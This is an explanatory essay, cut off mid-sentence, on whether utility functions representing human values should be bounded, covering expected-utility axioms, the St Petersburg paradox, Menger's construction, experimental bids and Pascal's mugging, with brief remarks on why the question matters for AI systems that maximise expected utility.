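# Bounded and unbounded utility in models of human values

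## What it means for a utility function to be bounded

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The function is bounded above if some finite number is greater than the utility of every outcome, and bounded below if some finite number is less than the utility of every outcome. Economists and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether a utility function for human values should have such limits. The answer affects how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous benefit compared with a modest benefit that is certain. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because engineers often train AI systems to maximise a score fitted to human judgements, and a capable system may find outcomes unlike any that people judged.

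### Utility and expected utility

Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This order doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this example to show how a lottery can measure where Bangkok falls between the two. The person can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and we raise the chance of Cardiff until they no longer mind which they get. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, and we give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4, because that is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4).

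We can then use the numbers to rank gambles that the person has not been asked about. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375. A gamble with a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 60 per cent chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.4, so the person should prefer it to the coin toss.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when preferences fit this pattern. Their conditions concern prospects, meaning sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities:

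- Completeness: of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two the person prefers.

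If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks prospects just as the person does. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that builds the function much as the holiday example does. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Each outcome in between gets the probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The proof covers a finite list of outcomes, where every utility function is bounded because the list has a highest and a lowest utility. Whether utility has a limit is an open question only when outcomes can keep improving, as with years of life or the number of people helped.

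An unbounded utility function still gives every outcome a finite utility, but there is no largest one. Continuity already excludes infinitely good or bad outcomes, since no lottery with a chance of one could be exactly as good as an ordinary outcome. Some people find this hard to accept because they feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

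The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. A scale that assigns 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff represents the same preferences between lotteries as one that assigns them 1, 4 and 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Rescaling preserves the ratios between differences, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Rescaling can therefore move a limit but can never create or remove one, and a ceiling of 1 and a ceiling of a billion may describe the same person. A ceiling is informative only when its distance above ordinary goods is measured against the differences between those goods.

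Boundedness is a claim about gambles, because an unbounded utility function can be rescaled into a bounded one without changing the order of outcomes that are certain. Replacing u with u/(1 + u), for instance, turns utilities of 10 and 1,000 into about 0.909 and 0.999, which keeps their order but changes how gambles compare. On the original scale, a 1 per cent chance of the larger prize (and otherwise nothing, at utility 0) is as good as the smaller prize for certain. On the new scale, the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.01, against 0.909 for the smaller prize.

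### Diminishing utility is not bounded utility

Most people get less from an extra thousand dollars when they are rich than when they are poor. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. A utility function with this property does not have to level off at some height, as the three curves below show. Here x is the amount of some good. Because the units of utility are arbitrary, the meaningful comparison is along each row.

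| Utility function | x = 1 | x = 100 | x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: u = x | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Natural logarithm: u = ln x | 0 | 4.61 | 13.82 |
| u = 1 − exp(−x/100) | 0.00995 | 0.632 | just under 1 |

The natural logarithm keeps flattening as x grows, but it has no upper bound. One more unit of x adds 0.69 to utility at x = 1, about 0.01 at x = 100, and about a millionth at x = 1,000,000. But multiplying x by ten thousand always adds 9.21, however large x already is, so utility eventually passes any given number. It reaches 1,000 when x is roughly 10^434.

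The exponential curve in the bottom row never passes 1. By x = 100 it has risen 63 per cent of the way to 1, and all further increases in x can add no more than 0.368 in total. At x = 1,000,000 the gap to 1 is a decimal with more than four thousand zeros before its first nonzero digit.

Both curves flatten, but they differ in how fast their increments shrink. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows past any number even though its terms shrink toward zero, while the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) make the same point about risk aversion, which expected utility theory represents with a flattening curve. A bound requires the contribution of each extra unit to fall quickly enough, which ordinary risk aversion does not guarantee. They regard a decline that fast as a fairly extreme degree of caution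 about large payoffs.

A function can also have an upper bound but no lower bound. The exponential curve is an example if negative values of x stand for harms. Its utility is about −22,025 at x = −1,000 and falls more and more steeply as x decreases. The function x/(100 + |x|) is bounded on both sides, staying between −1 and 1. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, propose several functions with bounds on both sides, partly in response to the St Petersburg game, a gamble whose average payout is infinite.

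### A test by choices

We can tell whether a person's utility function levels off only from their choices, because we can't inspect the function itself. Utility is bounded above if, for some good outcome and some small enough probability, the person would never give up the certainty of that outcome for that probability of a better one, no matter how much better.

Suppose someone has x = 1 and must choose between x = 100 for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bigger prize, staying at 1 if they lose. With linear utility, the gamble is better if the prize is above 99,001. With logarithmic utility, the prize must exceed 10^2,000. With the bounded exponential curve, no prize is large enough, and even a 62 per cent chance of the best thing imaginable is worse than 100 for certain. The logarithm and the exponential curve would lead to the same decision on this gamble for any prize that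 anyone could offer, so an ordinary refusal of a long shot is weak evidence that a person's utility is bounded.

Suppose the status quo has utility 0, a certain outcome has utility s, and a gamble gives a prize with probability p and the status quo otherwise. If utility has no ceiling, some prize has a utility greater than s/p, so a chance p of that prize has an expected utility greater than s. If utility has a ceiling M, no prize has a utility greater than M, so any chance smaller than s/M has an expected utility below s. With a ceiling, then, any certain improvement on the status quo is better than a small enough chance of any prize. On the exponential curve, going from 1 to 2 for certain is better than any chance below about 1 in 100 of any prize.

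Beckstead and Thomas call a view reckless if it gives up any sure good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. Many other authors call such views fanatical. A view is timid if in some cases no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny loss of probability. Someone who ranks prospects by expected utility is reckless exactly when their utility is unbounded above, and timid exactly when it is bounded above. Timidity arises on the exponential curve, for example, because utility at x = 761 is already 99.95 per cent of its maximum. Someone certain of that outcome should therefore refuse to trade it for a 99.9 per cent chance of any prize, however large.

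The height of a utility function's upper bound can matter as much in practice as whether the bound exists. Kosonen notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that if the bound is very high, the resulting choices can still look fanatical. Suppose the bound is worth a trillion times as much as saving one life. A one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome near the bound then has about a thousand times the expected utility of saving that life for certain.

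Similarly, utility is bounded below, or has a floor, if for some bad outcome and some small probability, facing that probability of a worse outcome, however terrible, is never worse than suffering the bad outcome for certain. Without a floor, a person should accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering for sufficiently many more. Someone can consistently want utility to be bounded above but not below, or the reverse.

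### Three things called "human values"

The test applies to whatever the function represents, and "human values" can mean at least three things: what people choose, what makes their lives go well, and what they judge morally good. AI researchers often don't say which they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

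The word "utility" has encouraged the confusion. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use it both for a number that represents a person's preferences and for the person's good, or wellbeing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides only the number that represents preferences. Broome asks the reader to imagine that the goodness of a day depends on the hours a person spends thinking about deep philosophical problems. One hour for certain and an even chance of two hours or none have the same expected good, but a person may reasonably prefer the certain hour. Their utility then rises more and more slowly as their good increases, and if the increases shrink fast enough, their utility is bounded even though their good is not.

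The economist Kenneth Arrow had warned against the same confusion in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. Arrow pointed out that one could square the numbers on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. The original scale is convenient for describing choices under risk, but Arrow saw no special ethical significance in it. John Harsanyi, another economist, replied that these utilities do belong in ethics, because they express how much importance people attach to their various needs. Broome thinks this reply relies on the ambiguity of the word "utility", though he adds that Harsanyi had a better argument available. If Arrow is right, a person's pattern of refusing long shots could show that the utility function describing their choices is bounded without showing whether their wellbeing has a limit.

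Moral value can be unbounded even if each person's wellbeing is bounded. Suppose that no single life can contain more than 100 units of wellbeing. Total utilitarianism holds that the goodness of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so a million lives at that maximum are worth 100 million units, and the sum has no limit as the number of lives grows. The reverse is also possible. Someone might think that a life can keep getting better without limit for the person living it, but that past some point further gains to one fortunate person add almost nothing to the goodness of the world.

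All of this assumes that people have utility functions, and they may not. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some human values are incommensurable, so a person may have no settled preference between two options, which violates completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Experiments on risky choice also find common patterns that violate independence. No utility function, bounded or unbounded, can represent preferences like these.

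A utility function can be treated as an approximation to a person's present preferences or as a description of the values they would reach after enough reflection. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists these as separate hypotheses, and the function might be bounded under one and unbounded under the other. The choice test requires neither interpretation. One can ask even a person whose preferences fit no utility function whether a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough prize would be better than a long and happy life for certain.

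## The St Petersburg game and the argument for a bound

The oldest argument for a limit on utility comes from a game of chance. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if it first comes on the second, four if on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling at each further toss. Heads first comes on toss n with probability 1/2^n, and the prize is then 2^(n−1) ducats, so each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected payoff:

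1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + ... = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + ...

This sum grows without limit. Someone who judged gambles by their average payoff should therefore pay any price to play once, even though they have a 15 in 16 chance of winning eight ducats or less.

Nicolas Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, posed the puzzle to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713, using a die instead of the coin. Richard Pulskamp translated their letters into English in 2013 as *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*. Montmort replied that the problem had no difficulty, but he was still asking for more time three years later. The game is named after the journal of the St Petersburg academy, in which Nicolas's cousin Daniel published a solution in 1738.

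### Cramer's and Bernoulli's answers

The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had sent Nicolas a solution in a letter of May 1728, ten years before Daniel's. He wrote that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while people of good sense value it by the use they can make of it. He calculated the game's value under two assumptions about that use.

Cramer first supposed that any prize above 2^24 ducats, about 16.8 million, was worth no more to him than 2^24. Each of the first 24 tosses then adds half a ducat to the expected value, or 12 in all. The chance of a longer game is 1/2^24, and every longer game counts as 2^24 ducats, so longer games add one more ducat, making the expected value 13 ducats instead of infinite.

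He admitted that this was not quite right, since 100 million ducats give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So he also tried a utility equal to the square root of the prize:

1/2 × √1 + 1/4 × √2 + 1/8 × √4 + ... = √2 / (2(√2 − 1)) ≈ 1.71

This figure is in units of utility. Squaring it gives the certain sum that is as good as the game, about 2.91 ducats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports 2.9 as the expected utility, but Cramer reached that number after squaring.

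Daniel Bernoulli's paper, published in English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, starts with a poor man who finds a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man could reasonably sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. This makes utility the logarithm of wealth, so the value of the St Petersburg game depends on how much the player owns. Bernoulli calculated that the game is worth exactly two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, four to someone with a hundred and six to someone with a thousand. A person would need nearly 300 billion ducats to value it at twenty.

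Nicolas accepted neither answer. He told Cramer that people refuse to pay twenty ducats because they treat a very small chance of winning as zero, whatever use they might have for the money. He told Daniel that the puzzle was about what one player fairly owes another, which does not depend on how much pleasure either gets from winning.

Of these three utility functions, only Cramer's capped function is bounded. The square root and the logarithm grow without limit, but for two centuries they seemed enough to resolve the St Petersburg paradox.

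### Menger's larger prizes

The root and the logarithm give the game a finite value only because its prizes grow slowly enough. In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that one can choose faster-growing prizes. The economist Kenneth Arrow later restated the construction, and *Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011) quotes his restatement at length.

If a utility function u has no upper bound, then for each n there is a prize x_n with a utility of at least 2^n. If the game pays x_n when heads first comes up on toss n, which has probability 1/2^n, each n adds at least 1/2^n × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility. The sum therefore diverges, as it did in the original game.

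For Cramer's square root, prizes of 4^n ducats are large enough. For the logarithm of the prize, they have to be exp(2^n):

| Heads first comes on toss | Probability | Prize for the square root (ducats) | Prize for the logarithm (ducats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 54.60 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 64 | 2,981 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 256 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1,024 | 79 trillion |

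Shrinking every prize by the same factor does not make the expected utility finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that someone with logarithmic utility should prefer even a tiny fraction of such a lottery to any fixed sum. Dividing every prize by a million, for instance, subtracts 13.8 from the utility of each, which leaves the expected utility infinite.

If a utility function never exceeds M, its expected value cannot exceed M either, so no choice of prizes can make it infinite. For someone who starts with nothing and has the bounded utility function 1 − exp(−x/100), the original game is worth about 4 ducats. The game in the last column of the table is worth about 50 ducats to them, even though its fifth prize is 79 trillion.

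Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit, and leading economists agreed. Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism". Seidl argued in *The Petersburg Paradox* (2012) that only bounded utility avoids the problem, and that the rival solutions are disguised attempts to find a behavioural reason for the bound.

### From refusing to pay to a bound

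The argument has four premises:

1. Whatever the prizes, no sensible person would pay an unlimited price for one turn at a game of this kind.
2. A sensible person's preferences follow expected utility, even for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.
3. If utility has no upper bound, some game of this kind has infinite expected utility.
4. A person who follows expected utility should pay any price for a game whose expected utility is infinite.

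If all four premises are true, a sensible person's utility is bounded above. A similar argument for a lower bound uses a game with ever larger harms that no sensible person would pay an unlimited price to avoid. Menger's construction proves the third premise, so critics have to reject one of the others or deny that the game matters.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because no bank can cover every prize. Capping the prizes greatly lowers the game's value. In the modern version the prizes start at two dollars, so each toss adds one dollar to the expected payoff. If the bank can pay at most 2^40 dollars, about 1.1 trillion, the first forty tosses add $40 and all longer games together add $1, for an expected payoff of $41. The same bank could pay in full only the first four of the prizes Menger designed for logarithmic utility. With that cap, Menger's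 game is worth about $309 to someone with logarithmic utility and no other money. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that utility needs no bound when money, and everything it can buy, is already limited.

But this helps only a person who is certain of the limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson reply that any non-zero probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. If someone gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to the offer being genuine, its expected utility is as large as if they were sure. The prizes also don't have to be money. The economist Robert Aumann suggested open-ended experiences such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that might have spectacular results.

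A cap on prizes also leaves the shape of the utility function unchanged below the cap. Someone whose utility is linear in dollars should still prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of the bank's $1.1 trillion to a certain $1,000.

**Averages over time.** Ole Peters, a physicist, rejects using expected values for a single person's choices. Peters and Gell-Mann describe a player who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets everything on a coin that multiplies the money by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average multiplier is 1.05, so after 100 tosses the average across very many players is about $131.50. But a typical player gets about 50 heads and 50 tails and ends up with half a cent. The average is high only because a few players become enormously rich, and no one else can share in their winnings.

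Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, evaluates a gamble by how fast a player's wealth would grow if they took similar gambles repeatedly. When gains and losses multiply wealth, this growth rate equals the expected change in the logarithm of wealth. For the original game, a player who follows this rule refuses to pay more than some finite price, just like someone who maximises expected logarithmic utility, but Peters needs no assumption about how much people enjoy money.

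Peters also found that Menger had left the ticket price out of his calculation. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so someone with logarithmic utility should refuse any ticket that could bankrupt them, however large the prizes. In Menger's version of the game, even the smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so a player could safely pay everything they own. But someone with logarithmic utility would still refuse some prices, so the fourth premise is false as it stands.

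People who followed Peters's criterion would still pay far too much. If a player has $100,000 and the logarithmic prizes in the table are in dollars, the criterion allows any price below $100,007.39. A player who pays the full $100,000 has a seven in eight chance of ending up with $2,981 or less. Peters accepts that following the criterion literally would be unwise here, because it assumes that people can play similar games as often as they like and recover their losses. He thinks mathematics has little to offer when someone meets a game only once in a lifetime.

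The economist Alexis Akira Toda objects to the whole programme, arguing in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) that Peters and his collaborators have produced few testable predictions. The method is also hard to apply to human values in general, because it requires a quantity that grows or shrinks from one round to the next, as wealth does. A single decision about how many strangers to rescue has no obvious quantity of that kind.

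Hájek and Harris Nover reject the first premise and accept that the game has infinite value. Suppose the organiser stops the modern version after ten tosses and pays nothing if heads has not come up by then. That game is worth $10, a version that stops after eleven tosses is worth $11, and so on. The full game is at least as good as every one of these, so they argue that it is worth paying any finite amount to play. On this view, people who refuse a high price have failed to appreciate how good the game is.

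One problem is that the game becomes better than every prize it could give. The player knows in advance that they will win some finite amount and that, whatever it is, they should have been willing to pay more than that to play. The philosopher James Joyce calls this absurd for someone who values gambles only as a means to what they might win.

Comparing infinite games also becomes hard. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays one dollar more than the St Petersburg game whatever happens, so it is plainly better, yet both have the same infinite expectation. In Nover and Hájek's Pasadena game, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. Multiplied by their probabilities and added in order, these payoffs give 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., which is about 0.69. Added in a different order, the same terms can come to half of that or to any other number, so the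 game has no definite expected utility.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, to make some of these comparisons. A 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game is then worth half as much as playing it, whereas ordinary arithmetic gives infinity for both. The game still outranks every finite prize, so this does not address Joyce's worry. With bounded utility, every gamble has a definite, finite expected utility, so none of these difficulties arises.

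### A long and happy life

Aumann had a simpler argument for a bound, which does not need infinitely many tosses or an unlimited bank. As Lehmann summarises it in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, if utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some outcome would be so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of getting it, with immediate death otherwise. Aumann found this very unreasonable.

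The argument also limits how high the bound could be. Suppose death has utility 0 and a long and happy life has utility 1. If a person would refuse to trade such a life for a chance p of any outcome, however good, and death otherwise, then p times the utility of that outcome cannot exceed 1, so no outcome has utility above 1/p. For someone who insists on at least a 50 per cent chance, the bound is at most twice the utility of a long and happy life. For someone who is sure of refusing only at one in a trillion, it might be a trillion times that utility. Most people would agree that no prize justifies an almost certain death, which is good evidence for a bound but leaves its height very uncertain.

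Lehmann points out that one can agree with Aumann and still reject bounded utility, by giving a long and happy life infinite utility. No one would then gamble such a life for an outcome with finite utility. Lehmann's example is a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. If a long life is infinitely better than those weeks, the patient should have the operation however small its chance of success, and Lehmann does not think this irrational. But assigning infinite utility violates the continuity condition, and it leads to a different kind of recklessness, since the patient gives up weeks they are sure of for an arbitrarily small chance of a long life.

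Aumann's argument concerns what a person wants for their own life. Someone could accept it and still think the moral value of saving other people's lives has no limit.

### When the axioms require a bound

Arrow thought a rational person's utility function should be bounded because otherwise the St Petersburg problem returns. Other writers say the axioms of expected utility theory already guarantee a bound, which would make the argument from the game unnecessary. Whether the axioms guarantee a bound depends on which gambles they cover.

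Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions do not require utility to be bounded if they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Someone who ranks such gambles by their average payout in dollars satisfies all four, and their utility is the number of dollars, which has no limit. Continuity rules out prizes of infinite value, but it does not limit how large finite values can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy blurs this distinction when it includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among those that make utility bounded, on the grounds that continuity rules out infinite values.

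The situation changes if continuity must also hold for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose utility is unbounded above. Let A be an outcome with utility 0, B an outcome with utility 1, and G a Menger game whose prizes have utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. G is better than B, and B is better than A, so continuity requires a probability p such that playing G with probability p, and getting A otherwise, is exactly as good as B.

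No such p exists. Suppose we stop G after N tosses and give the player A if heads has not come up by then. This shorter game has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of at least N, so a chance p of playing it is worth at least p × N, which is more than 1 when N is greater than 1/p. If p is 1/1,000, for example, 1,001 tosses are enough. A chance p of the full game is at least as good as a chance p of the shorter one, so it is better than B however small p is. Utility must therefore be bounded if continuity is to hold for infinite gambles.

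Another argument for the bound uses only gambles with two outcomes, but assumes that preferences carry over to limits. If utility has no upper bound, then for each whole number n there is a gamble that gives a 1/n chance of a prize with utility of at least n, and A otherwise. Each of these gambles is at least as good as B. As n increases, the chance of winning shrinks towards zero, so the gambles approach A for certain. If preferences carry over to the limit, A must be at least as good as B, which is false. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves more generally that independence together with this condition on limits makes utility bounded both above and below. A weaker form of continuity still gives a utility function, but not necessarily a bounded one.

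Someone with unbounded utility has an obvious reason to reject the condition on limits. On their view, the chance still matters however small it gets, because the prize grows to make up for it. The condition therefore comes very close to assuming what it is supposed to prove.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory that derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. Peter Fishburn later proved that it does imply a bound on utility. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces this result to two assumptions. The first is that the possible states of the world divide into infinitely many events, none of which the person treats as impossible. The second is that the person can rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to those events. If utility were unbounded, they would have to rank a Menger game too.

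The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* rejects the second assumption. It starts with finite gambles and extends the ranking only to infinite gambles that behave well as limits of finite ones. It leaves others unranked, such as a St Petersburg game in which every other prize is a loss, much as mathematicians accept that some functions have no integral. The post adds that it is circular to prefer Savage's axioms because they imply a bound. This seems right, since Savage's theorem supports a bound only if we have a separate reason to think that a rational person must be able to rank every infinite gamble.

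### What people bid

The argument began with the claim that people would not pay much for the game, and for a long time writers guessed at the amount. Cramer thought no one of good sense would pay twenty ducats. The philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, doubted that many people would pay even $25.

In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) had subjects bid real money on one game, and most offered less than twice the smallest prize. They also asked for bids on hypothetical variations. Ending the game early changed the bids little, but letting subjects play several times changed them a lot. Bids also rose in proportion to the smallest prize.

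Hayden and Platt think that people bid roughly the median payoff, the amount they are equally likely to fall short of or exceed. In the game that starts at one ducat, half of all games pay one ducat and the rest pay two or more, so any amount between one and two is a median. Removing the rare, enormous prizes leaves the median unchanged, and doubling every prize doubles it. Repeated play matters because someone who plays often is likely to win some of the larger prizes. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (Yukalov, 2021) cites a finding that the average payoff over N games in the modern version is about 1 + log₂ N, or 11 units after 1,024 games.

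The utility functions in this section do not explain such low bids. With Bernoulli's logarithm, a player who has 100,000 ducats should value the game at about nine ducats. Cramer's flat limit gives thirteen. The bounded function 1 − exp(−x/100) gives about four, and if every prize doubled, the value would rise only to seven. To bring the value down to two ducats, that function would have to reach 99.9 per cent of its maximum at about 24 ducats. Someone with that function would hardly care whether they won 24 ducats or 24,000, and almost nobody is like that.

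James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and Bodo Vogt offered people short versions of the game, with maximum lengths from one to nine tosses, each for slightly less than its average payout in euros. In this and several other experiments that Yukalov lists, most players preferred games with only a few tosses. The top prize in a nine-toss game was €512, far below any plausible limit on how useful money can be, so such a limit cannot explain why players turned down the longer games.

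People may bid little for the St Petersburg game because they ignore very unlikely outcomes, as Nicolas Bernoulli suggested to Cramer. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, varied the length of the game and found that people stopped offering more once it allowed six tails in a row. He concluded that they ignored outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. The low bids are therefore better evidence of a rule of thumb for coin games than of a bound on utility. The rule does not seem to hold for larger stakes, since many people insure their homes against fire even though the yearly risk is much lower than 1 in 64.

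## Pascal's mugging: tiny probabilities of vast value

Pascal's mugging raises a problem similar to that of the St Petersburg game, but with a single offer and a finite prize rather than an endless series of possible prizes. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who claims that our world is a computer simulation. The stranger threatens to use powers from outside the simulation to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars.

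The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 to the power of 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger. The victim is almost certain that the stranger is lying, but the small remaining chance, multiplied by that many deaths, can outweigh five dollars.

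In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to return more money tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal replies that this promise is much harder to believe, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much.

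The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he counts every further happy day as equally good, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 days in exchange for a wallet worth one, so he hands it over.

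### From the wager to the mugging

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. A common reply is that other gods are possible, including one who sends only atheists to heaven. Every action then has some chance of an infinite reward and therefore infinite expected utility, so the wager gives us no more reason to believe in God than to do anything else.

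This reply fails against the mugger, who promises only finite amounts. The victim also can't assume that the mugger is just as likely to do the opposite of what they promise, so that the two possibilities cancel out. As Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Pascal's Muggle*, nothing makes the two chances exactly equal. The mugger's words are at least slight evidence one way or the other, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a difference in the trillionth decimal place would settle the decision.

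The mugging also avoids some objections to the St Petersburg argument. The offer has only two outcomes, so the argument doesn't assume that a rational person must be able to rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The offer's expected utility is finite, so no one has to compare infinities.

### The argument for a bound

The argument has four premises:

1. A sensible person would refuse to pay, whatever the mugger promised.
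2. A sensible person's preferences follow expected utility, even when probabilities are tiny.
3. A sensible person gives every such promise some chance of coming true. As the promise grows, this chance shrinks slowly enough that the chance times the promised utility eventually passes any given number.
4. If utility has no upper bound, the mugger can promise an outcome with any finite utility.

If the last three premises are true, someone with unbounded utility should pay once the promise is large enough. This contradicts the first premise, so a sensible person's utility must be bounded above. The version with a threat supports a lower bound in the same way.

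People often defend the second premise by saying that maximising expected utility almost certainly works out best over many gambles. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a case where this is false. Every fifty years, Satan offers humanity a toss of a biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10^100). If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next offer. The chance of getting heads even once in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. Accepting every offer maximises expected utility, but it almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. A defender of the second premise must therefore rely on the axioms of expected utility theory rather than long-run averages.

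### Short descriptions of enormous numbers

Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal to state one probability for a promise of any size before revealing how much he is promising. A more careful victim would wait and give larger promises a lower probability. Yudkowsky defends the third premise by arguing that, on a standard theory of reasoning, the probability does not fall nearly fast enough to offset the growth in what is promised.

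Solomonoff induction is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its initial probability for every extra bit in the program. A 20-bit hypothesis starts with a probability of about one in a million. The penalty depends on the program's length, and a short program can specify an enormous number.

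Suppose the mugger offers to save 10^100 lives. A full description of the story would have to cover another universe, its laws of physics and a being who wants the wallet, so it might well take more than 332 bits. This would put the story's probability below about 10^−100, and the expected number of lives saved below about one. Now suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives. To offset that number, the description would have to take about 3 × 10^100 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet a googolplex can be defined in a few words. Adding one more arrow to 3↑↑↑3 might lengthen the description by ten bits, which divides the probability by 1,024 but multiplies the number of lives by a vastly larger factor.

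The mugger in Bostrom's dialogue promises 10^18 days, but Yudkowsky would assign a probability below 10^−18 to a stranger's claim to have such powers. He therefore thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the problem.

He was mainly worried about artificial intelligence. A person dismisses the mugger with a laugh, but an AI system programmed to compute expected utilities by Solomonoff's method would have no instinct telling it to stop. (A related problem can arise in a system that is unsure whether human values are bounded, because the unbounded possibility has more at stake.)

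### When expected utility does not converge

Refusing the mugger does not solve the problem, because an action can have a tiny probability of vast benefit or harm even when no one makes an offer. A person deciding whether to make tea could consider a hypothesis on which boiling the kettle saves 3↑↑↑3 lives, then a less likely one on which it kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and so on. If the utility function is unbounded, the sum over all such hypotheses may not converge.

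De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that it does not, under four assumptions:

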